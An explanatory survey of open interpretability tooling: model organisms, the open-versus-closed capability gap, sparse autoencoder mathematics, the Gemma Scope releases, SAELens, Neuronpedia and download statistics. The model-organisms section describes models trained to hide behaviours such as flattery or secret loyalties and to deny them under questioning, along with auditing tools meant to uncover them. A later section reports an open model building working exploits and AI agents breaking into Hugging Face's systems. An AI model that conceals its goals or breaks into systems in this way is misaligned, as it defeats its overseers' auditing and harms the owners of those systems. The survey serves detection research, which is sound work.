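In the developers' own tests, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Think came close to Qwen 3 32B, whose data is not public. OLMo scored 96.2 to Qwen's 95.4 on a set of mathematics problems, but 57.5 to 67.3 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Few outsiders could rerun its training from the beginning. Ettinger and colleagues trained the original 32-billion-parameter model for about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. Changing a late stretch of training, as in the pronoun experiment, costs much less.

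### Released model organisms

To judge whether a method can find hidden flaws, researchers need to test it on models whose flaws they already know. They can use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an undesirable trait so that others can study it. Publishing the fine-tuned weights lets a second group try a different detection method on the same trait. If the training set is also published, that group can train the trait into another model and check whether the first result depended on the original model.

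For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained and released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). They also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B.

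An automated investigator identified the model's hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that generates many fragments of raw text for the model to continue. Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents. It largely disappeared for models that had learned from conversations and then gone through the stricter training against confession, so testing only the document-trained models would have overstated the tool's usefulness.

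Other groups soon used the release. Kane and colleagues tested their fine-tuning method on seven of the Qwen organisms, selected by preregistered criteria for how clearly each one showed its behaviour. The method distinguished all seven from ordinary Qwen 3 14B. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead built its own organisms from four of AuditBench's document collections, using AuditBench's training procedure.

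Training sets are often more widely useful than weights because they work with any base model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B separately on three published sets of harmful advice, covering medicine, finance and extreme sports. The same three attention heads ranked among the five most influential in all three resulting models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) brings together 49 dataset files, 41 of which had reportedly caused emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Thirty of the 41 pair each bad answer with a good answer to the same prompt, so researchers can separate the effect of the bad answers from that of the subject matter.

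A shared organism can also mislead everyone who uses it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies 33 organisms built on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It compares each organism's activations with those of its base model on text unrelated to the trait, and finds that the differences reveal what the fine-tuning was for. A detection method might succeed on these organisms by picking up such traces, which may be absent from a model that acquired the same trait in ordinary training.

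*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found further damage in two suites of model organisms that other groups had released. The organisms in Pando, built on Gemma 2 2B, follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Those in the Model Organism Lottery are versions of OLMo 2 1B given harmless quirks by several training methods. In a sample of 80 Pando organisms, the average score for general conversation was 85.7% of the base model's, and a score for how natural their written reasoning looked was 46.7%.

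Wang and colleagues then trained the same 80 rules into the same base model using another method, DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of imitating examples. The organisms' conversation and reasoning abilities recovered significantly. Wang and colleagues also reran Pando's tests of interpretability tools. The logit lens, which converts activations from a model's middle layers into predicted words, improved most at exposing the hidden rule in organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the tool's earlier failures came from damage to the organisms. Because Wang and colleagues could reuse the original rules and adapters, they could trace the damage to the training method.

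They also propose blending an organism with its base model. For a LoRA adapter, the blend reduces to changing one number:

$$(1-q)\,W_0 + q\left(W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right) = W_0 + q\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The result is the base model at $q = 0$ and the full organism at $q = 1$. Values in between weaken the trait but preserve more of the model's normal behaviour. Alongside the paper, the group released a new set of organisms whose medical reasoning is biased by a patient's gender, age or race.

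### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest models are closed, so nobody outside can rerun a company's experiments on their internals.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

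Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary by skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the leading open model of June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI cautions that this result does not extend to other abilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its publications on the subject, includes several further estimates.

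| Published | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers are hard to compare over time because the tests differ. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap had narrowed. But Epoch AI's October estimate, for the newer GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of AISI's latest range. An open model that matches a closed one on benchmarks still has different weights and may reach the same scores by other mechanisms, so repeating a closed-model experiment on it would be a replication rather than a rerun.

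There is a serious argument against closing the gap by releasing ever stronger weights. A company that runs its own model can monitor users, ban them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the company permanently loses these options once people have downloaded the weights, and that users can often remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox security fixes to build working attacks on versions without those fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

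Supporters of open release reply that defenders benefit too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such defences can stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which works on AI risk, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals can.

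AISI itself lists safety research among the benefits of open weights, and some of its own work depends on them. But most of the experiments described above used models far weaker than GLM-5.2, and releasing those weaker models adds little danger. The conflict between research benefits and risks is sharper for researchers who want to know whether their findings hold in the most capable models. The kind of remote access that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues proposed would give them some of what they need.

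### From small models to large ones

Experiments often use models much smaller than the best open ones, so it is unclear whether their findings apply to larger models. Qwen3-235B, which newer open models have since overtaken on Epoch AI's index, has 235 billion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as GPT-2 small and about 78 times as many as the model Haseeb and Tahir used.

Pythia allows a fair test over part of the range because its models differ in size but were trained on the same data. Biderman and colleagues tested the pronoun change on models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and stereotyped answers became less common in all four. In the largest, the bias on WinoBias reversed.

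Another result in the same paper did not hold across model sizes. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models answer questions more accurately when the relevant names or numbers occur often in their training data. This correlation appeared in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, but was largely absent from smaller models. A researcher who had studied only Pythia 1B might have concluded that frequency hardly matters. The smaller models rarely answered these questions correctly, so their accuracy could vary little with frequency. Small models are therefore a better guide to abilities they already have than to those that appear only in larger models.

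Even this evidence covers only models of up to 12 billion parameters. Only the companies that own the largest closed models can check whether a mechanism found in a small model also exists in theirs, but outside researchers can repeat an experiment on open models of several sizes and see whether the effect grows, shrinks or disappears.

Researchers also need to vary the model family. Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, while the similarly sized Qwen 3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not, so a study that used only Qwen would have found no distress to explain. When Kane and colleagues fine-tuned all three on distressed answers, Gemma needed only 15 to 25% of the adapter's parameters to match the distress it showed after full training, and the other two fell short at those fractions.

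## Released sparse autoencoders and the public catalogue of their features

Two researchers who run the same text through the same Gemma weights will get the same activations, but they need a way to describe what those activations contain. In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream at each token is a list of 2,304 numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Gorton encountered the same problem with the curve neurons of InceptionV1.

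The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this view as largely an intuition, with limited evidence outside toy models. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such directions without deciding in advance what they should mean.

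### The mathematics of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, converts it into a much longer list $f$ with $M$ entries, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder produces $f$, and the decoder produces the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the language model's activation space, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions plus a bias, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls these learned directions latents and keeps the word "feature" for the concepts that the language model may use. Many other writers use "feature" for both.

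Training adjusts the matrices to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The L0 "norm", $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, is the number of non-zero entries in $f$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each active latent. People also use L0 to mean the average of this number over many tokens. An SAE with an L0 of 50 typically uses about 50 of its thousands of latents to describe each activation.

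With the biases set to zero, a dictionary that contains the two axis directions can write the activation $x = (3, 4)$ as $3\cdot(1,0) + 4\cdot(0,1)$. A dictionary that contains the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ can write it as $5\cdot(0.6, 0.8)$. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is just the penalty on active latents. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 0.2 for the two axis directions and 0.1 for the single direction. If many activations lie along $(0.6, 0.8)$, training will tend to give that direction its own latent.

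The same penalty makes SAEs drop small components. An exact description of $(3, 0.2)$ with the axis directions has a total loss of 0.2. Leaving out the second latent adds a squared error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ but lowers the total loss to 0.14, so training favors the inexact description. The loss measures only the size of the missing part, but a small component could still matter a great deal to later layers.

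The function $\sigma$ decides which latents are active. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives every latent $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z)_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU controls whether a latent is active without changing how strongly it responds when it is. With thresholds of 1, it turns encoder outputs of 0.4 and 3 into 0 and 3. The older ReLU function sets only negative numbers to zero, so an SAE that uses ReLU has to subtract 0.4 from the latent's input to silence a weak response of 0.4. This also shrinks a strong response of 3 to 2.6.

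Early SAEs also used an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the entries instead of counting them. Goodfire's first SAE used ReLU and L1, and its researchers often found "echo" features that responded to similar inputs. This did not surprise them. If a dictionary holds two copies of $(0.6, 0.8)$, the SAE can write $(3, 4)$ as 2.5 of each, which has the same L1 penalty as 5 of one copy but twice the L0 penalty.

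Penalizing L0, the number of active latents, makes training harder, however, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves that number unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Lieberum and colleagues used a smoothed estimate of the gradient instead. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replaced the linear penalty with one on the squared difference between L0 and a chosen target, such as 50.

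### Transcoders

An SAE on the output of an MLP layer describes what the layer wrote but not how it arrived at it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. If $x$ is the input and $y$ the output, its reconstruction loss is

$$\lVert y - (W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2$$

A researcher can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace its latents from one layer to another. Suppose latent $i$ in an early layer has value $f_i$ and writes in direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer reads the stream through encoder weights $w_j$. If the researcher holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ at the same position is proportional to $f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$. For $f_i = 5$, $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w_j = (1, 0)$, that product is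 3. Connections between latents across an ordinary MLP don't reduce to such a simple product, because its neurons apply a nonlinear function in between.

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear. A skip transcoder handles this part with one extra matrix, adding $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the prediction, so the latents can represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that the extra matrix improved reconstruction at a given sparsity.

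In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the stream before one MLP but can write to the output of that MLP and of every later one:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} f_k + b_\ell$$

Here $f_k$ holds the latents that read at layer $k$. A concept that several consecutive MLPs help to write may then need only one latent instead of one per layer. However, this design requires a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers. A 26-layer model therefore needs $26 \times 27 / 2 = 351$ decoder matrices, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. Researchers use transcoders mainly for circuit tracing, which maps the connections between active latents on one prompt.

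### What a full set costs

A university group can train a single small SAE. An SAE with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has $2 \times 16{,}384 \times 2{,}304$, or about 75.5 million, weights in its encoder and decoder matrices. That is about 3% of the size of the language model.

But one SAE covers only one place in one layer, and a behaviour may depend on many places across the model. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. SAEs of this width on just the MLP output and residual stream of every layer would have about 3.9 billion weights, one and a half times as many as the model itself. A single SAE with a million latents has 4.8 billion. Researchers also want SAEs at several sparsity levels, because they don't know beforehand which level will suit a given question.

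Lieberum and colleagues trained each 16,384-latent SAE on activations from 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. At the precision they used, 4 billion activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream take up about 37 terabytes. They kept the activations on disk because they calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them. Storing them also let the team retrain an SAE with a different value of $\lambda$ whenever they wanted.

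They saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations and used more than 20% of the computing power it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. They produced more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately, with hundreds of billions of parameters in total.

Google DeepMind's announcement of the second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters. The storage is about five times that of the 2024 project, if both figures count the same things. McDougall and colleagues give no compute total to compare with the 2024 project's, which was 20% of GPT-3's. They explain why the multi-layer models took so much compute to train, and how they saved time by starting each one from SAEs already trained on single layers.

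Few groups outside large companies could repeat either project, and it would be wasteful if they did. Both sets of weights are on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt them if they give credit. Anyone who can run the language model can run one of the small SAEs on the same hardware.

### What the two releases contain

Both releases place SAEs at the same three sites in a block: the combined output of the attention heads before the attention layer's final linear step, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. The releases differ mostly in coverage.

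| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | All in every model |
| Latents per SAE | 16k to 1 million | 16k and 256k in every layer, up to 1 million in four layers |
| Sparsity | Several levels for each SAE | Target L0 of 10 and 100 in every layer; 10, 50 and 150 in four layers |
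| Transcoders | One set, for 2B | Every layer of every model, with and without the skip matrix |
| Multi-layer models | None | Crosscoders for every model, cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Chat-tuned versions | Three layers of 9B | A version of everything |

The four layers with the wider choice of SAEs lie about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Only the residual stream has SAEs with a million latents. A crosscoder here is an SAE trained on all four layers together. Each of its latents reads from one layer and may write to that layer and later ones.

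Some parts of the releases are mainly for studying SAEs themselves. The 2024 release includes a series of SAEs on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of 9B, with the number of latents doubling at each step from 16,384 to 524,288. Researchers can use the series to examine feature splitting, where one latent in a narrow SAE seems to split into several more specialised latents in a wider one. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra copies of SAEs that differ only in their random seed, for one combination of width and L0 in each of the larger sweeps. A latent that appears in only one copy may be an accident of training the SAE, so a claim that the language model "has" that concept would need other evidence.

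The chat-tuned versions address a concern about the 2024 release. Lieberum and colleagues had trained nearly all of their SAEs on base models, which only continue text, while many safety questions concern models that hold conversations. They inserted the base SAEs into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much worse it predicted 1,024 of its own replies. The increase in prediction error was small, and only slightly larger than with SAEs trained on the chat model. The gap in reconstruction error was wider. They speculated that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next token. However, they trained the chat SAEs on ordinary documents wrapped in the chat format, so the comparison could not show how much SAEs would gain from training on real conversations.

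Working with Llama 3 8B, Goodfire's researchers found that SAEs trained on non-chat text transferred less well to chat applications, and conjectured that these SAEs missed features that occur on the chat format's special tokens. Their assessment of the transfer was partly qualitative. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs by further training each base SAE on Gemma 3's replies to prompts from two public collections of conversations. Users can therefore compare each chat SAE directly with the base SAE it was trained from.

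In the 2024 release, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders damaged Gemma 2 2B's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did at the same L0. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had earlier found the reverse in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues suggested several possible reasons, including a difference between the two language models, JumpReLU helping SAEs more than transcoders, and errors in either group's code. Because the transcoders and SAEs are both public, other researchers can investigate the discrepancy without training them again.

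The technical papers for both releases warn that researchers have not agreed on how to measure SAE quality. Reconstruction and sparsity are easy to compute, but good scores on them do not guarantee that the latents help with any task. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) offered a common set of eight evaluations.

### Conflicting labels for the same files

The documents that accompany Gemma Scope 2 use different figures for the size of the same SAEs. McDougall and colleagues list them with "256k" latents, while *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind forum post that introduced the release, gives 262k. Both figures refer to $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ latents, which equals 256 × 1,024.

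The sparsity labels are harder to reconcile. The technical paper gives target L0 values of 10, 50, 100 and 150. The forum post sorts the SAEs into "small" (10 to 20), "medium" (30 to 60) and "big" (90 to 150). Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the Hugging Face description of the files for the 4B chat model, calls the top range "large" and starts it at 60. The label "large" therefore doesn't specify an SAE's L0, but the configuration file saved with every SAE contains the exact figure.

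The same Hugging Face page contains some mistakes. It describes one folder for the 4B model as containing SAEs for the 270M model, apparently a leftover from a template. Its sample code also requests layer 12 from the four-layer set, but McDougall and colleagues list the 4B model's four layers as 9, 17, 22 and 29. A newcomer who starts from the sample code could spend hours finding the problem.

### Naming a latent with SAELens

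SAELens is an open-source library for training SAEs and for loading those that others have released. With it, a user needs two strings to obtain a particular SAE:

```python
sae_id = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
release = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release, sae_id)

latents = sae.encode(activations)
rebuilt = sae.decode(latents)
```

The `release` string identifies the collection, here Gemma Scope's SAEs for the residual stream of the pretrained Gemma 2 2B. The `sae_id` specifies layer 12 and the width, and "canonical" marks the default SAE among several sparsity levels. Together with a position in the list that `encode` returns, the two strings identify one latent. Someone who reads about latent 1,000 of this SAE can load the same column of the same matrix and test it on new text. The strings are necessary because latent 1,000 of another SAE is generally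 an unrelated direction.

The SAELens registry covers the well-known releases, and the library can also load any SAE trained with it from Hugging Face, given the repository name and file path. For example, one Hugging Face user has published an SAE for layer 31 of OLMo 3 7B Think, with 163,840 latents and a reported normalised error of about 0.33 (dams2005, *olmo-3-7b-think-saes*). Anyone can publish an SAE this way without the maintainers' agreement or a quality check.

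The SAEs are ordinary PyTorch modules, so they accept activations from any source. SAELens' *Usage Guide* has examples for plain Hugging Face models, NNsight and TransformerLens. In TransformerLens, the user can attach an SAE to the model and read or change the SAE's latents at a hook point, like any other activation. The old `HookedTransformer` class does not support Gemma 3, so the guide uses the bridge from TransformerLens 3 for Gemma Scope 2.

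Attaching an SAE replaces the activation with an imperfect reconstruction, and this alone changes the model's behaviour. To avoid it, a user can switch on an error term, $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$, which adds back whatever the SAE missed. If the user then changes latent $i$ from $f_i$ to $\tilde{f}_i$, the new activation is

$$\tilde{x} = x + (\tilde{f}_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

Including the error term of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) ensures that only the edited latent makes a difference. Otherwise, the measured effect of ablating a latent would also include the effect of the SAE's reconstruction errors.

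Most SAEs were trained on raw activations, and according to the SAELens guide, the weight processing that TransformerLens applied by default may break them. The transcoders in the 2024 Gemma Scope are an exception. Lieberum and colleagues folded the normalisation weights into the MLP before training them, and published the TransformerLens settings that reproduce this. If one person uses the original model and another uses the folded one, they can disagree about whether the same latent is active on the same text. In the small folding example given earlier, a transcoder latent that reads the first entry of the normalised vector with a threshold of 2 would have the value 4 on the original model and 0 on the folded one, where that entry is only 1.

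### Neuronpedia

To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher has to run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent is most active. The website Neuronpedia publishes the results for tens of millions of latents.

Every latent on Neuronpedia has its own page, and the link identifies the model, layer, SAE and latent number. For example, latent 26 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small comes from a set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream. Its page shows two automatic explanations, "mentions of blog posts" and "references to blog posts and related content", and the location of the SAE's weights on Hugging Face. The pages also show the passages that activate a latent most, how often it is active, and the output tokens whose scores it raises most. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether it activates the latent.

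Users can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to its activations as it writes. In an example from Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2, the model normally answers a question about its favourite activities by saying it has no feelings or preferences. With a set of "pirate" latents switched on, it says it likes plundering for treasure.

All these functions are available through an API, so a program can look up or steer thousands of latents. A search box finds latents whose explanations resemble a phrase, or those most active on a given text.

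The design of Neuronpedia's pages comes from dashboards that Anthropic published for its own SAEs, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, a post that introduced the site as a research platform. Callum McDougall, later the lead author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper, reproduced the dashboards in an open library called SAE Vis, and Neuronpedia built its interface on that library.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023, originally as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI and data from Nanda's earlier site Neuroscope. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site was for a time an online game in which players wrote explanations for neurons and a language model scored them. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow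 research question. In early 2024, under Bloom's direction, the project closed the game and turned to supporting researchers. It opened its API that March.

On 31 March 2025 Lin released the code. He also published the site's public data, more than 4 terabytes covering 11 models, over 60 million latents and over 50 million explanations. Anyone can now run a private copy, load their own SAEs into it, and export the results for others to import. Lin said he made the change because each collaboration with a research group had taken up his team's engineering time, and with the code public, researchers could write the part that concerned their own method.

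The catalogue has since grown well beyond SAEs. In January 2026 it added the Assistant Axis, a tool for monitoring and stabilising a language model's assistant character. That month Neuronpedia was still labelling the new Gemma latents, according to a notice on its *Gemma Scope 2* page, although all the weights were already on Hugging Face. That spring it added an updated circuit tracer and natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin presented the autoencoders as a new collaboration with Anthropic. By November 2026 Neuronpedia also offered Anthropic's tool for browsing attention heads and 1.3 million community explanations. Its neuron data covered 8.6 million neurons in nine models, more models than when Lin set out to catalogue neurons in 2023.

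New SAEs are still coming out, and every new model needs its own set because the old SAEs describe directions in a different network. Google DeepMind had written in the forum post for Gemma Scope 2 that it no longer prioritized fundamental research on SAEs, though it hoped the release would still be useful. David Chanin, who co-authored SAELens, supplied the SAEs for Gemma 4 on Neuronpedia, as well as SAEs for Qwen 3.5 and OLMo 3 7B. Alibaba has released its own set for Qwen.

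### How an automatic label can mislead

Language models write most of the 50 million explanations, which are too many to write by hand. In Goodfire's procedure, researchers collect passages that activate a latent, both weakly and strongly, and ask Claude what the passages have in common. They score Claude's explanation by giving it to a model along with two passages, only one of which activates the latent, and counting how often the model picks the right one.

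A latent's label depends on the model that writes it. Neuronpedia shows two labels for latent 1,026 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "phrases that introduce or emphasize a specific point or concept", while GPT-4o mini wrote that the latent responds to the word "namely" and its context. Someone who reads only GPT-3.5 Turbo's label would expect the latent to respond to "importantly" or "in particular", and might build an experiment on that. They can check in less than a minute by typing those words into the test box on the page.

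A label that is too broad may still score well on the usual test. If the comparison passages come from random text, the label "phrases that introduce a point" is specific enough to pick out the passage containing "namely". Goodfire therefore added a stricter test, in which the model must pick the right passage from four, and the three wrong ones come from latents with very similar labels.

A label can also describe the wrong aspect of a latent. Goodfire's researchers found that many of the most influential latents are active on punctuation or special tokens, where the model stores information about the surrounding text. The labelling model is given examples of a latent active on full stops, so it labels the latent as being about full stops rather than the information stored there.

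A label based on activating passages summarises when a latent is active. Even if it predicts every activation correctly, it can be a poor guide to what happens when someone steers with the latent. When Goodfire's researchers steered with their latents, some worked reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The researchers suspected that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an SAE on one layer captures only part of them.

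Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, written for a general audience, describes a feature as "essentially a detector" that lights up whenever the AI recognises a specific concept. This fits the best latents but is too strong a claim about all of them. The links to pages for individual latents help because those pages show the evidence as well as the label, so a reader who doubts a claim about a latent can look at the passages and propose a better explanation.

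### Downloads and hosted services

A researcher can use an SAE by downloading its weights or by sending requests to a company that runs it. Goodfire has offered both. In September 2024 it opened a website where people could chat with Llama 3 8B while adjusting its features. In January 2025 it published *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* and released the weights of the SAEs that ran behind Ember, its hosted interface for programmers. They cover layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of the 8B model.

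In February 2026 Goodfire noted in its original post that it had deprecated the demo and the API. The downloadable weights do not depend on either, and Neuronpedia still listed the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in November 2026. That SAE is useful for studying AuditBench's main set of model organisms, which are fine-tuned versions of the same model, though fine-tuning may have shifted their activations away from those the SAE was trained on. The 2024 demo used an SAE for Llama 3 8B that was not included in the January 2025 release, so someone who adjusted a feature in the demo and recorded the result cannot rerun the experiment with the released weights.

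Hosted services spare users the need for their own graphics processor and let the company keep some control. Goodfire filtered out many harmful features before opening the demo and invited safety researchers to ask for them. Nobody can restrict access this way to files that thousands of people may already have copied. AISI raised this as an objection to releasing powerful models. But an SAE for an older model adds little danger, and the permanence of released files mostly benefits research.

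Neuronpedia is a hosted service that depends on grants and donations. If it closed, its links, live tests and steering would stop working. Another group could restart it from the public code and exported data. In the meantime, readers could still identify a latent if the paper discussing it gave the SAE's release, identifier and latent number as well as a link.

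## What usage records show

Anyone can install TransformerLens or download a sparse autoencoder without telling the developers why. Most usage figures therefore count downloads, and very few count experiments.

### Package downloads

Python programmers usually install libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of software packages, and outside services publish download totals. One of these services, DepScope, listed 19,350 weekly downloads for TransformerLens on 30 April 2026. Its *sae-lens* page listed 18,241 for SAELens a day later, and it had listed 6,807 for NNsight on 20 March. Monthly totals for earlier dates come from the *sae-lens* and *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* pages of Ecosyste.ms, an open database of packages. The table converts the weekly figures to monthly ones.

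| Downloads per month | June 2024 | April 2025 | March to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens | 2,577 | 16,800 | about 79,000 |
| NNsight | 2,970 | no figure | about 29,500 |
| TransformerLens | no figure | no figure | about 83,900 |

By these counts, SAELens downloads grew about thirtyfold in two years and NNsight downloads about tenfold. SAELens started from a low base because it was first released two months before the first count.

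PyPI doesn't display download totals, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. The installer pip keeps a cache, so a second installation on the same computer may not count. Mirrors, which are copies of PyPI on other servers, can raise or lower a total, and some people run scripts to inflate it. In the guide's example, about 7% of downloads of the testing package pytest came through programs other than pip. Automated testing also raises totals, because a test server may reinstall every package each time a programmer proposes a change.

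The download totals for TransformerLens and SAELens also overlap. SAELens needs TransformerLens to run, so installing SAELens on a fresh machine downloads both. If every SAELens download had included a copy of TransformerLens, only about 1,100 of the 19,350 weekly TransformerLens downloads would have come from anywhere else. The true number is probably higher, since many machines already have a copy, but the two totals still can't be added together or treated as separate groups of users.

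Even an accurate download total would show little about cumulative work, because researchers download the same file whether they rerun a published experiment, start a new project or give up after an hour.

### Graphs made on Neuronpedia

The number of attribution graphs generated on Neuronpedia comes closer to a count of research. An attribution graph is a diagram of which latents influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. In a joint post of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, reported that people had generated over 7,000 of them. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, had presented the tool on 13 June, so most of the graphs probably date from that summer.

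Making a graph takes more intent than installing a package, because the user has to choose a prompt and run the analysis. But each graph covers only one prompt, and an interested user can make dozens in an afternoon. The total doesn't show how many people made graphs or how many graphs led to a finding. Graphs can be shared by link, and Lindsey and colleagues linked to two of their own, including one on how Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A count of graphs that a second person had opened, altered and written about would be much more informative.

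Some of Neuronpedia's other large numbers measure what is available. In June 2026 the blog invited readers to explore more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. That figure would be the same even if most of the catalogue's pages had no readers.

### Papers, citations and the growth of the field

NDIF keeps the clearest count of papers. Its website lists 32 under "Research Using NDIF" but does not date the total. NDIF asks authors who use NNsight or the remote service to cite the ICLR paper and send an email, which helps the project track its impact. It also has an automated program to find papers "citing or using" its tools. DepScope's figure for a single week of NNsight downloads is more than 200 times the number of papers listed.

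TransformerLens has a gallery of work done with the library instead of a count. The gallery contains eight papers and posts, all from 2023, and Nanda is an author of five of them. It gives newcomers examples but leaves out most later work with the library. Citations are also harder to trace than for NNsight, because the recommended citation for TransformerLens is its GitHub page, and databases of academic papers often don't index such pages.

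Many papers cite tools, models or datasets without using them. *nnterp* (2025), which introduces another interface for interpretability experiments, cites TransformerLens, NNsight and pyvene in its review of existing tools. A simple citation count would add one for each library. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) instead sorts papers that cite Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, by how they use it. It separates papers that only mention the dataset from those that use it, then divides the second group into papers that use the data for safety research and papers that use it only to benchmark a new optimisation algorithm. The same sorting would be useful for Gemma Scope, since a paper can cite it as an example of an SAE release without using any of its SAEs.

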